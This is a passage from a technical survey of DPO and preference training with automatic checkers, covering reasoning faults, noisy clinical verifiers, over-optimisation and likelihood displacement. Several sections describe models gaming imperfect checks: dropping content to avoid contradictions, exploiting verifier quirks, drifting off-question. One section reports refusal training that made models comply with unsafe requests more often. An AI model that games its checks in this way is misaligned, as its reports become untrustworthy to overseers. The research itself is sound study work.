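Matching the final answer, with or without a key, does not check the model's reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the faults found by reading correct answers from a Qwen3 4B model trained on outcomes alone. In one case, the model calculated $x=-5$ instead of 5, but the question asked for $|x|$, so the answer was right. In another, it divided by $x$ without checking that $x$ wasn't zero. The "miracle steps" of the title are correct results that appear suddenly after invalid work, such as $x=1003$ with no justification.

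Larger models do this too. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 70B answered a problem from AIME, a difficult school competition, without any intermediate calculation. On AIME, general-purpose models had a much higher rate of faulty solutions with correct answers than models specialised in mathematics.

A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning can become the preferred output in a pair, and DPO then makes that reasoning more likely. The risk is greatest with multiple-choice questions. If a model guesses among four options 30 times, it will be right seven or eight times on average, and each lucky guess will be scored as correct. Pang and colleagues still saw accuracy on ARC-Challenge rise by nine points, and take this as a sign that the method tolerates the noise. But the benchmark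 also checks only final answers, so it can't show whether the reasoning improved.

Xiong and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes gave a memorised answer despite a faulty solution. They removed solutions in which the last piece of code failed but the model ignored the error and gave the right answer. This catches only mistakes that make code fail, so a program that runs but uses the wrong method would not be removed.

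### DPO and online reinforcement learning in 2026

Newer models leave less room for improvement on the older benchmarks. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3 4B Instruct, which already solved 94% of GSM8K. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 problems. SFT and DPO used these solutions, with about 1,800 pairs for DPO, while online GRPO trained on the Qwen model's own solutions.

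| Training | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2026 (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 5 |
| SFT | 87.6 | 2 |
| DPO | 94.2 | 4 |
| Online GRPO | 93.7 | 6 |

Neither DPO nor GRPO clearly improved on the starting model. A difference of two AIME problems means little, and elsewhere the same paper reports nine correct for DPO on the same 30 problems. SFT on the stronger model's solutions substantially lowered the GSM8K score, whereas similar training had helped the weaker models in CodeDPO. DPO avoided that drop, but its learning rate was a tenth of SFT's and it changed the weights far less, so it may simply have left a good model mostly as it was.

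Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, combined the two methods. They studied instructions with about eight requirements on average. A program can check some of these, such as valid JSON output, but others, such as an encouraging tone, need judgement.

The first stage trains on the requirements that need judgement, with a version of DPO that compares one preferred response $y^+$ with three dispreferred ones. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, its loss is

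$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r(y^+)}}{e^{\hat r(y^+)}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{\hat r(y_i^-)}}$$

With a single dispreferred response, this loss is the same as the ordinary DPO loss. The team produced responses that were worse in a known way by having strong models answer altered instructions, which left out half or all of the requirements or reversed their meaning. The second stage uses GRPO, and the reward is the share of checkable requirements that a response meets.

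The table shows the percentage of prompts on which Qwen2.5 7B met every requirement under strict marking, for two instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| DPO on all requirements | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on all requirements | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning, both on all requirements | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 |

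Reinforcement learning beat DPO when each was used alone, but DPO trained on a fixed set of responses from other models, while reinforcement learning sampled from the model being trained. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the freshness of the samples mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, so fresher samples could explain some or all of reinforcement learning's lead here.

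The case for using both stages is stronger. On IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B scored 79.4% with the first stage alone, 80.2% with the second alone and 87.0% with both. Tulu 3 8B scored 80.1%, 85.1% and 90.4% respectively. These are single training runs, but gains of five to seven points over the better single stage on two models are unlikely to be chance.

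## When the checker is itself a model: clinical summaries checked claim by claim

Checking a summary of a hospital stay means reading the patient's notes and deciding whether they support each statement. A language model can do this cheaply enough to label thousands of summaries, but it makes mistakes.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, built preference pairs with a verifier of this kind. Their method, VERI-DPO, trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write the Brief Hospital Course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

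### From claims to a preference pair

For each of 72 patients, the team made 30 prompts containing excerpts from the patient's record, and the model wrote eight summaries per prompt. A program split each summary into claims, roughly one per sentence, and searched the record for passages that shared words with each claim. The verifier then read the claim and the passages and chose one of three labels:

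- **Supported:** the record establishes the claim.
- **Not Supported:** the record contradicts the claim, for example by documenting a different operation.
- **Not Addressed:** the record doesn't settle the matter. "Creatinine improved after fluids" gets this label if the notes mention fluids and creatinine values but show no clear improvement.

If $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of claims with each label, in that order, and $n$ is their total, the summary's score is

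$$U=n_A-3n_B-0.5n_C+0.25\min(n,12)-2dn-2h$$

Here $d$ is the fraction of repeated text and $h$ is the number of stray remarks about the task. A contradicted claim lowers the score three times as much as a supported one raises it. The $\min(n,12)$ term rewards each additional claim up to the twelfth.

Two summaries of the same record became a preference pair only if they met all of these conditions:

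- Their scores differed by at least 2.
- Their numbers of claims differed by at most six.
- The preferred summary had at most two Not Supported labels, and at most one high-confidence label of that kind.
- The dispreferred summary had at least one high-confidence Not Supported label.

About 70% of the prompts yielded a pair, 1,513 in total. The preferred summaries averaged 0.5 Not Supported labels, and the dispreferred ones averaged 4.8.

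### How wrong can the verifier be?

The verifier was Med42-8B, a medical language model that the team fine-tuned on claims clinicians had labelled. On eight patients kept out of its training, only about 29% of its high-confidence Not Supported labels were correct, and those labels covered 18% of the contradicted claims. About 8% of all claims were contradicted, so a flagged claim was 3.6 times as likely as an average one to be contradicted.

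At these rates, if 80 of 1,000 claims were contradicted, the verifier would flag about 14 of those 80 and 35 of the other 920. If its errors were independent, a flawless summary of 18 claims would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one flag, and a summary of the same length with five contradicted claims would have a 78% chance. A single flag is therefore poor evidence about which of two summaries is better.

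Total counts are more reliable because independent errors partly average out, and VERI-DPO keeps only pairs with a clear difference. But averaging doesn't remove errors that are always in the same direction. If the verifier tends to accept any claim that includes a precise date, summaries with precise dates will win too often throughout the dataset, and DPO will make invented dates more likely.

### Scoring higher by saying less

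A summariser can avoid contradictions by making fewer claims. Suppose a patient came in with pneumonia, developed kidney problems and left with two changed prescriptions. One summary covers all of this in 12 claims, three of them wrong. A second, shorter one mentions only that the patient had pneumonia, took antibiotics, improved and went home. A third covers everything with one mistake.

| Invented summary | Supported | Not Supported | Share Not Supported | VERI-DPO score |
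|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, three mistakes | 9 | 3 | 25% | 3 |
| Brief | 4 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| Full, one mistake | 11 | 1 | 8% | 11 |

If the score were the share of contradicted claims, the brief summary would rank first, and DPO would train the model to leave out the kidney problems. VERI-DPO's score ranks the full summary with one mistake first. But the brief summary still scores 2 points higher than the one with three mistakes, which is enough to form a pair. The limit on claim counts excludes this pair because the summaries differ by eight claims.

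Good pairs don't guarantee that the trained model will keep writing full summaries. Liu and colleagues therefore also restricted which version of the model they would accept. On 48 prompts from the eight held-out patients, they chose the version with the lowest share of Not Supported claims, subject to three conditions:

- At least 80% of its summaries passed an output-quality check.
- Their average length was at least 95% of the untrained model's.
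- They contained, on average, at most 0.5 fewer claims than the untrained model's.

A model that wrote only brief summaries would fail the conditions on both length and number of claims. Padding could restore the length but not the lost claims. However, none of the conditions measures whether the claims are important, so a model could replace "developed kidney failure" with "slept well on the second night" and still pass.

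### Do the gains hold under another judge?

The team tested the chosen model on 120 prompts from 20 new patients. They compared it with a model trained by SFT on the preferred summaries alone, and with best-of-8, in which the untrained model writes eight summaries and the verifier picks one. They also used GPT-4o, which was not involved in training or selection, as a second judge.

| Method | Not Supported, training verifier (%) | Not Supported, GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
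|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.7 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| SFT | 10.1 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best-of-8 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 2,159 |

VERI-DPO did best under both judges, and its summaries became longer and contained more supported claims, so it didn't improve by saying less. It also beat best-of-8 while generating only one summary per prompt, although best-of-8 chose its summaries using a slightly different score. SFT achieved little, as in several of the coding experiments where models imitated their own best outputs.

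The Not Supported rate fell by 82% when the training verifier judged the summaries, but by 45% when GPT-4o did. Part of the larger drop may come from the model learning the verifier's quirks. But the judges also used different evidence. GPT-4o saw only the excerpts in the prompt, while the verifier searched the whole record, so the gap can't be attributed to quirks alone.

Two researchers who work on clinical text compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote them. In 100 judgements, they rated VERI-DPO's summary more faithful 56 times and the untrained model's 18 times. They also rated VERI-DPO's summary better at preserving important information 47 times, against 20 for the untrained model's, which is the best evidence that VERI-DPO wasn't padding its summaries with trivial claims. They weren't practising clinicians, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

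The gain was much smaller on 1,000 later patients from the same hospital system. The Not Supported rate fell from 1.9% to 0.9% under the training verifier, and from 11.2% to 10.2% under GPT-4o. The number of claims per summary stayed the same. Here both judges labelled the same claims, but GPT-4o found far more contradictions, so at least one of them is often wrong.

### What the coverage rules add

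To see which selection rules mattered, the team trained new models on pairs chosen in four ways, with three random seeds each.

| Pairs | Not Supported, training verifier (%) | Not Supported, GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.3 | 7.4 | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| No rules about Not Supported labels | 2.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| No coverage or repetition rules | 1.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 0.090 |
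| Random pairs | 10.3 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 0.084 |

Without the coverage and repetition rules, the preferred summaries had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the dispreferred ones. The model trained on these pairs scored almost as highly with the training verifier as the one trained with all the rules, but its summaries had more contradictions and fewer supported claims according to GPT-4o, and were five times as repetitive.

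However, training on random pairs led to about the same repetition, so the result is not a clear case of a model gaming its verifier. The rules probably reduced a fault the model already had. Even without the rules, the trained model did better than the untrained one when evaluated with GPT-4o.

Dropping the rules about Not Supported labels did no harm under GPT-4o. This is consistent with the high rate of false alarms, because requiring one unreliable label adds little when the counts already differ by a lot.

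### LoV3D: stable pairs are not proof of a valid score

The weights in VERI-DPO's score are a judgement call. The penalty for a contradiction is 3, but it could have been 5. In *LoV3D*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter for a model that reports signs of dementia from brain scans.

The model writes its findings in a fixed format, so a program can compare them with reference labels. For follow-up scans, the score combines five parts: the condition of each brain region (weight 0.25), the diagnosis (0.25), change since the last scan (0.20), consistency of the reasoning (0.15) and accuracy of the closing summary (0.15). A wrong diagnosis also reduces the whole score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of four sampled reports form a preference pair.

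Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the pairs under four other weightings, such as equal weights or extra weight on the diagnosis, and between 91% and 97% of the pairs stayed the same. Picking a best and a worst report at random would reproduce a given pair only one time in 12, so the choice of weights has little effect on the data.

This is to be expected when one report is better on every part. If report P scores 0.9 on anatomy and 0.8 on diagnosis, and report Q scores 0.5 and 0.4, P scores higher overall under any positive weights.

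But all five weightings used the same reference labels. The labels for brain regions come from FreeSurfer, a program that measures brain volumes and is less certain in shrunken tissue. If FreeSurfer consistently overestimates the size of one region, every weighting will reward reports that make the same mistake. The test therefore shows that the pairs are stable but not that the labels are correct. The diagnosis labels are more reliable because they come from clinical assessments. The team also didn't train models on the alternative pairs, so the effect of the weighting on the final model is unknown.

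Diagnostic accuracy rose only slightly with DPO, from 93.3% to 93.7%, or two more correct diagnoses in 479 scans. False reports of severe shrinkage or enlargement fell from 4.1% to 2.2% of normal regions, but this measure again relies on FreeSurfer's labels. The text also became much closer to the reference reports. Some of that may be imitation, because the team used the reference report as the preferred output whenever all four samples were poor.

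### True statements that don't answer the question

Guards on length and number of claims can fail when the model is free to choose its subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give accurate long answers to factual questions. Their checker, VeriScore, uses language models to split an answer into claims and compare each with web search results. The researchers paired the answers that differed most in their share of supported claims, and required the two lengths to be within about 10% of each other.

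| Training | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a relevance reward | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

After DPO, a higher share of the claims in the answers were supported, and the number of supported claims rose slightly, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers in most comparisons. The win rate measures general helpfulness, so a judge may undervalue accuracy. Still, GRPO with a relevance reward reached the same accuracy without the drop in win rate, which suggests that DPO had made the answers worse in some other way.

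The team's reinforcement learning experiments suggest what that might be. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. GRPO without the relevance reward also raised accuracy, to 69.7%, but its win rate was 43.5%. Adding a reward for more supported claims raised accuracy further and lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues didn't establish that DPO also made answers drift away from the question.

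### Can several imperfect metrics correct each other?

Combining metrics helps if they make different mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained four models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using two metrics to choose the preference pairs. One measured how similar the summary was to the source, and the other used a language model to judge whether the source implied the summary. They evaluated the trained models with AlignScore, a stronger accuracy metric that had played no part in choosing the pairs.

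With one metric, DPO lowered AlignScore in 13 of 32 runs. When the team kept only pairs on which both metrics agreed, AlignScore rose in all 16 runs. This rule discarded roughly 30% of the pairs.

Both metrics measure consistency with the source, so even together they don't penalise a summary for leaving things out. ChatGPT preferred the summaries from before DPO in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by modest margins, and its stated reason was that they contained more detail.

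Even metrics for the same property can conflict. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. One metric is higher when inserting a mistake into the reasoning has a large effect on the answer. Another is higher when rewording the reasoning has no effect. Training on the first lowered the second in eight of 12 cases, counting SFT and DPO together. Across four such metrics, training on one improved another about two thirds of the time.

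Other experiments found no such trade-off. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024) trained a translation model with DPO on one learned metric, and scores on two others rose as well, unlike in the earlier translation runs, where BLEURT rose and COMET fell. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained with a single reward model and found no consistent decline on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. Those tests would not show whether everyday answers had become padded or less relevant.

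### Over-optimisation

A model can improve and then get worse as training continues, even though the training loss keeps falling. This is called over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured it in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that learned to summarise Reddit posts from human preferences. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the quality of the summaries, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a small beta, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data. Neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably predicted quality.

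One cause is that DPO's loss depends only on the outputs in the pairs. Suppose a noisy verifier ranks A above B in one pair and B above A in another, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. That could mean 50% each, or 1% each with the other 98% on an output C that nobody has checked.

A perfect check would not solve this problem. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used one reward model both to label the pairs and to define true quality, so the labels were correct by definition. With a beta of 0.01, the quality of DPO's outputs still peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. They prevented the decline in these experiments by giving less weight to pairs that the current policy had become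 unlikely to write.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats over-optimisation in DPO as overfitting to the training pairs, which is a different problem from exploiting a flawed reward model. With an automatic check, both can happen at once, because the pairs contain the check's mistakes and too much training on them can also damage outputs that the check never scored.

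Stopping early helps with both problems, but only if the measure used to decide when to stop can detect the damage. VERI-DPO chose its model with the same verifier that had labelled the pairs. The paper's conditions on quality, length and claims would catch a collapse into short or broken text, but a version that had learned to exploit the verifier's errors would look like an improvement. Choosing with a second judge would reduce this risk, though an unbiased final test would then require a third judge.

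## Why the preferred output can become less likely

DPO can widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred outputs while making both outputs less likely. Suppose training moves the log-probability of the preferred output from −10 to −12 and that of the dispreferred output from −11 to −20. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards become −0.2 and −0.9, so the reward margin rises from 0 to 0.7 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. But the model is now only about a seventh as likely to write the preferred output as before.

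The average log-probability of the preferred outputs can fall during training even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so any probability the pair loses goes to other outputs. In the example, the two outputs had only 0.006% of the probability, and losing that would hardly matter by itself. But all outputs depend on the same weights, so training that makes one correct solution less likely probably makes similar ones less likely too. The loss function doesn't control which outputs become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those outputs are as good as the preferred one, such as the same solution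 worded differently, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### When the preferred output falls

The DPO gradient shows when this happens. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred outputs. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction $s_w-s_l$. For a small step on one pair, the log-probability of the preferred output therefore changes in proportion to

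$$\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$$

The first term comes from raising the probability of the preferred output, and the second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the dispreferred one. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the overlap between the two gradients as a cosine $\rho$, which is 1 when they point the same way. The preferred output loses probability whenever $\rho\,\|s_l\|>\|s_w\|$.

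Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and the dispreferred gradient is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. The update pushes the preferred output up by 1 unit and down by 1.2, so it falls by 0.2. It pushes the dispreferred output up by 1.2 and down by 2.25, so it falls by 1.05. The margin grows by 0.85 even though both outputs have lost probability.

Two gradients of equal length cannot make the preferred output less likely in this calculation, however similar they are. But their lengths tend to become unequal during training, because the gradient of a log-probability generally gets longer as the probability shrinks. Pushing the dispreferred output's probability down therefore makes the next push stronger.

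### One prompt, one token

Earlier work attributed the preferred output's fall in probability to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the SFT that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

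| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
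| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

A fall in the preferred token's probability from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless when the probability moves to "yes" in lower case. It does damage when the preferred and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. The effect also appeared in models that had not been through SFT.

The preferred output can become less likely because of how a model scores possible next tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and its score before normalisation is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. Training the model to prefer one token (with vector $W_+$) over another (with vector $W_-$) moves $h$ in the direction $W_+-W_-$, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way.

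An invented example with two-number vectors shows how training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let "No" be (−2, 0), "Never" (−3, 1) and "Yes" (2, 0), where the first number represents agreement. "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No", (1, −1), points towards agreement. A small step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2 units, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but both fall relative to "Yes".

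### The CHES score

For longer outputs, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues treat them as freely adjustable, which simplifies a real network, and derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred output, and $H_-$ the same sum for the dispreferred output:

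$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\|H_+\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a higher score means that training pushes the preferred output's probability down more strongly. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data and no training. A longer dispreferred output adds more terms to $H_-$, which tends to raise the score, so a second version divides each sum by its number of tokens.

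To test the CHES score, the team used it to rank pairs from a dataset of chat responses, then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the preferred outputs fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

Pal and colleagues had proposed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a warning sign, but it did not predict displacement. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several research groups attribute displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways. The negative result for edit distance comes from chat data, where even the closest pairs probably differ in many words, so it may not apply to pairs of programs.

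### Training to refuse made the model comply

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to an answer that complied, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same type. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

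Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B were trained with DPO to prefer one refusal over another, and both then refused less often. On the training requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates dropped by similar amounts on requests the models had not seen in training. As with "No" and "Never", the training had moved probability to compliant responses.

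The team next trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, similar to the likelihood term in Iterative RPO, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Most of the pairs the filter kept contained one refusal and one compliant answer, so in this case a simple rule based on labels would have found many of the same pairs.

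### Programs that differ in one character

In the refusal experiment, similar answers usually had the same label. When program tests determine the scores, two nearly identical texts can have the largest possible score gap, as with the correct and broken sorting functions in the first section.

It is easy to produce pairs of outputs that are nearly identical but score very differently. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes small, plausible substitutions in 3,200 programs, such as `<` to `>=`, and 86.3% of these substitutions made the program fail its tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built 400 faulty Python programs from working ones, and half of the faulty programs need only a single-token repair. Such pairs also occur in ordinary training data. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) reports that the correct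 and incorrect programs in DPO pairs are often nearly identical. A large score gap therefore does not prevent displacement, because the two outputs can still have very similar text.

When the two outputs in a pair differ by only one character, the tokens before the difference cancel out of the DPO margin. At the difference, training favours the right character. After it, training raises the probability of the remaining tokens when they follow the right character and lowers the probability of the same tokens when they follow the wrong one. The model's hidden embeddings are nearly the same in both cases, so these two effects largely cancel.

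The CHES score of such a pair is close to zero because $H_+$ and $H_-$ are almost equal. Most pairs of unrelated texts score well below zero, so a filter that removes high-scoring pairs would probably remove this one. But a score near zero means that the upward and downward pulls on the preferred program are about equal, so the theory does not imply a large immediate fall in its probability.

The greater risk may build up over many steps. The margin grows in proportion to $\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, which is tiny for near-identical programs. If the difference between the gradients is half as large, the weights must move twice as far to reach the same margin, which can cause more side effects on other outputs.

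### Measurements on mathematics and code

Displacement does occur on automatically checked pairs. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) describes Eurus 7B, a model trained on 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps in mathematics, coding and logic, along with 340,000 chat pairs. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred outputs fell below zero, which means they became less likely than under the reference model. Scores fell from 55.5% to 50.6% on HumanEval, from 20.0% to 8.3% on LeetCode problems and from 32.6% to 28.3% on MATH. DPO on a 70-billion-parameter version failed altogether. KTO kept the preferred outputs' rewards positive and raised the 7B model's average score from 46.5 to 48.8, while DPO lowered it to 44.5.

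*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) reports the same fall in likelihood on the Eurus reasoning data. The Eurus team deliberately took the two outputs in each pair from different models to make them more varied, so these experiments don't show that near-identical texts caused the fall. Both papers suggest that the fall itself does the harm. Losing one good answer matters little for a chat request, which has many, but it matters more for a mathematics problem, where few of the possible answers are correct.

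Gradient measurements give more direct support for the mechanism. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared solutions to MATH problems with chat responses and film reviews. The gradients of preferred and dispreferred outputs overlapped much more on MATH, and the gradients of incorrect solutions were consistently larger than those of correct ones. These are the two conditions that make a preferred output less likely. When the researchers trained on the solutions with a simple reinforcement learning loss, both correct and incorrect solutions became less likely. In long runs, accuracy eventually dropped sharply.

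GRPO can also make correct answers less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, made a single GRPO update on one mathematics question at a time and measured how the probability of correct answers changed. On some questions it rose only slightly or fell. The gains were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Removing the part of the update that makes wrong answers less likely produced much larger gains, but it lowered average benchmark performance by 1.3%, so that part is useful overall.

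There is less evidence for code. Scores fell after plain DPO on GPT-4o's debugging pairs and in PLUM's trial with deliberately broken programs, but displacement may not have been the cause. None of these experiments varied how similar two programs were while keeping the score gap fixed and tracking the preferred program's probability, so it is still only an inference that pairs of programs that differ by one character are especially prone to displacement.

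The log-probability of preferred outputs can fall without the model getting worse. A team with an automatic check can test for this by sampling new outputs and scoring them. If the pass rate has not fallen, the probability has moved to other correct outputs.

### DPO-Positive: a penalty for falling below the reference

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred output becomes less likely than under the reference model. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the two implicit rewards, the loss is

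$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)$$

In the example at the start of this section, $\hat r_w$ is −0.2. With $\lambda$ set to 5, the penalty is 1, which reduces the margin from 0.7 to −0.3. The loss is then 0.85, higher than the 0.69 before training, so the penalty discourages this way of widening the margin.

However, the penalty doesn't limit how far the preferred output's log-probability can fall. With $\lambda$ at 5, the loss still decreases if the dispreferred output's log-probability falls more than six times as far, and log-probabilities have no lower limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *Rethinking DPO*. In their small artificial task, DPO-Positive stopped the preferred output from becoming less likely but barely raised its probability, and some outputs outside the pairs became more likely instead.

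Results with DPO-Positive are mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to repair programs with small edits, using pairs in which both repairs passed the tests and the smaller edit was preferred. On unfamiliar types of bug, the model fixed 287 of 400 programs after DPO-Positive and 315 after DPO, although its edits were smaller. With LoRA, DPO-Positive fixed 313.

### Weakening the push on the dispreferred output

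Cho and colleagues remove the incentive to push the dispreferred output down without limit. In the margin, their Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability of that output with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=\mu\,\pi_\theta+(1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\mu$ at 0.5, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability. The dispreferred output can therefore add at most $\beta\log 2$ to the margin, or 0.07 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and any further increase has to come from the preferred output. In the opening example, the margin would be −0.13 instead of 0.7. For a single pair, the preferred output also keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss stays below its starting value. This is not guaranteed for every pair in a dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

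Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on the Eurus reasoning pairs and tested it on GSM8K. It scored 30.0% with Bounded-DPO, 29.0% with DPO-Positive, 27.5% with DPO and 26.9% with DPO plus a likelihood term. They ran each setting once, and Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO-Positive is about 12 problems out of 1,319.

DPO always gives the two outputs equal weights, whereas other losses weight them separately. DIL-BCE, one alternative that Chen, Wu and colleagues analyse, weights the preferred output by $\sigma(-a)$ and the dispreferred one by $\sigma(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are their log-ratios to the reference model. In the opening example, $a$ is −2 and $b$ is −9, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.0001. Training has almost stopped lowering the dispreferred output's probability and is raising the preferred one's again. KTO also weights each output by its own reward.

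Chen, Wu and colleagues work out which weights keep the preferred output's probability from falling while the dispreferred output's probability falls. The ratio of the preferred weight to the dispreferred weight must lie between $\rho R$ and $R/\rho$, where $R$ is the length of the dispreferred gradient divided by that of the preferred one. In the earlier gradient example, this range is 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. Their method, reward calibration, adjusts the weights during training to keep the ratio near $R$, which is 1.5 in the example. It can be added to DPO or to most other pairwise losses.

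On Mistral 7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Most of the other losses already scored about 36 without calibration, so it mainly brought a failed DPO run up to their level. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. Separate weights don't guarantee stability either, since DDRO, a loss that uses them, averaged 16.5 on Mistral before calibration. All these models were trained on chat preferences, not on automatically checked pairs.

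### How the remedies compare on checked answers

Oh and colleagues compared several methods on solutions that an answer check had marked correct or incorrect. Each model generated eight solutions to every problem in the MATH training set. Their baseline, Off-RL, is the simple reinforcement learning loss mentioned above, which raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones. Their own method, FPA, estimates how likely each solution will be later in training, and starts lowering the probability of incorrect solutions less strongly before it has fallen far. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks.

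| Training | Qwen3 4B Base | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
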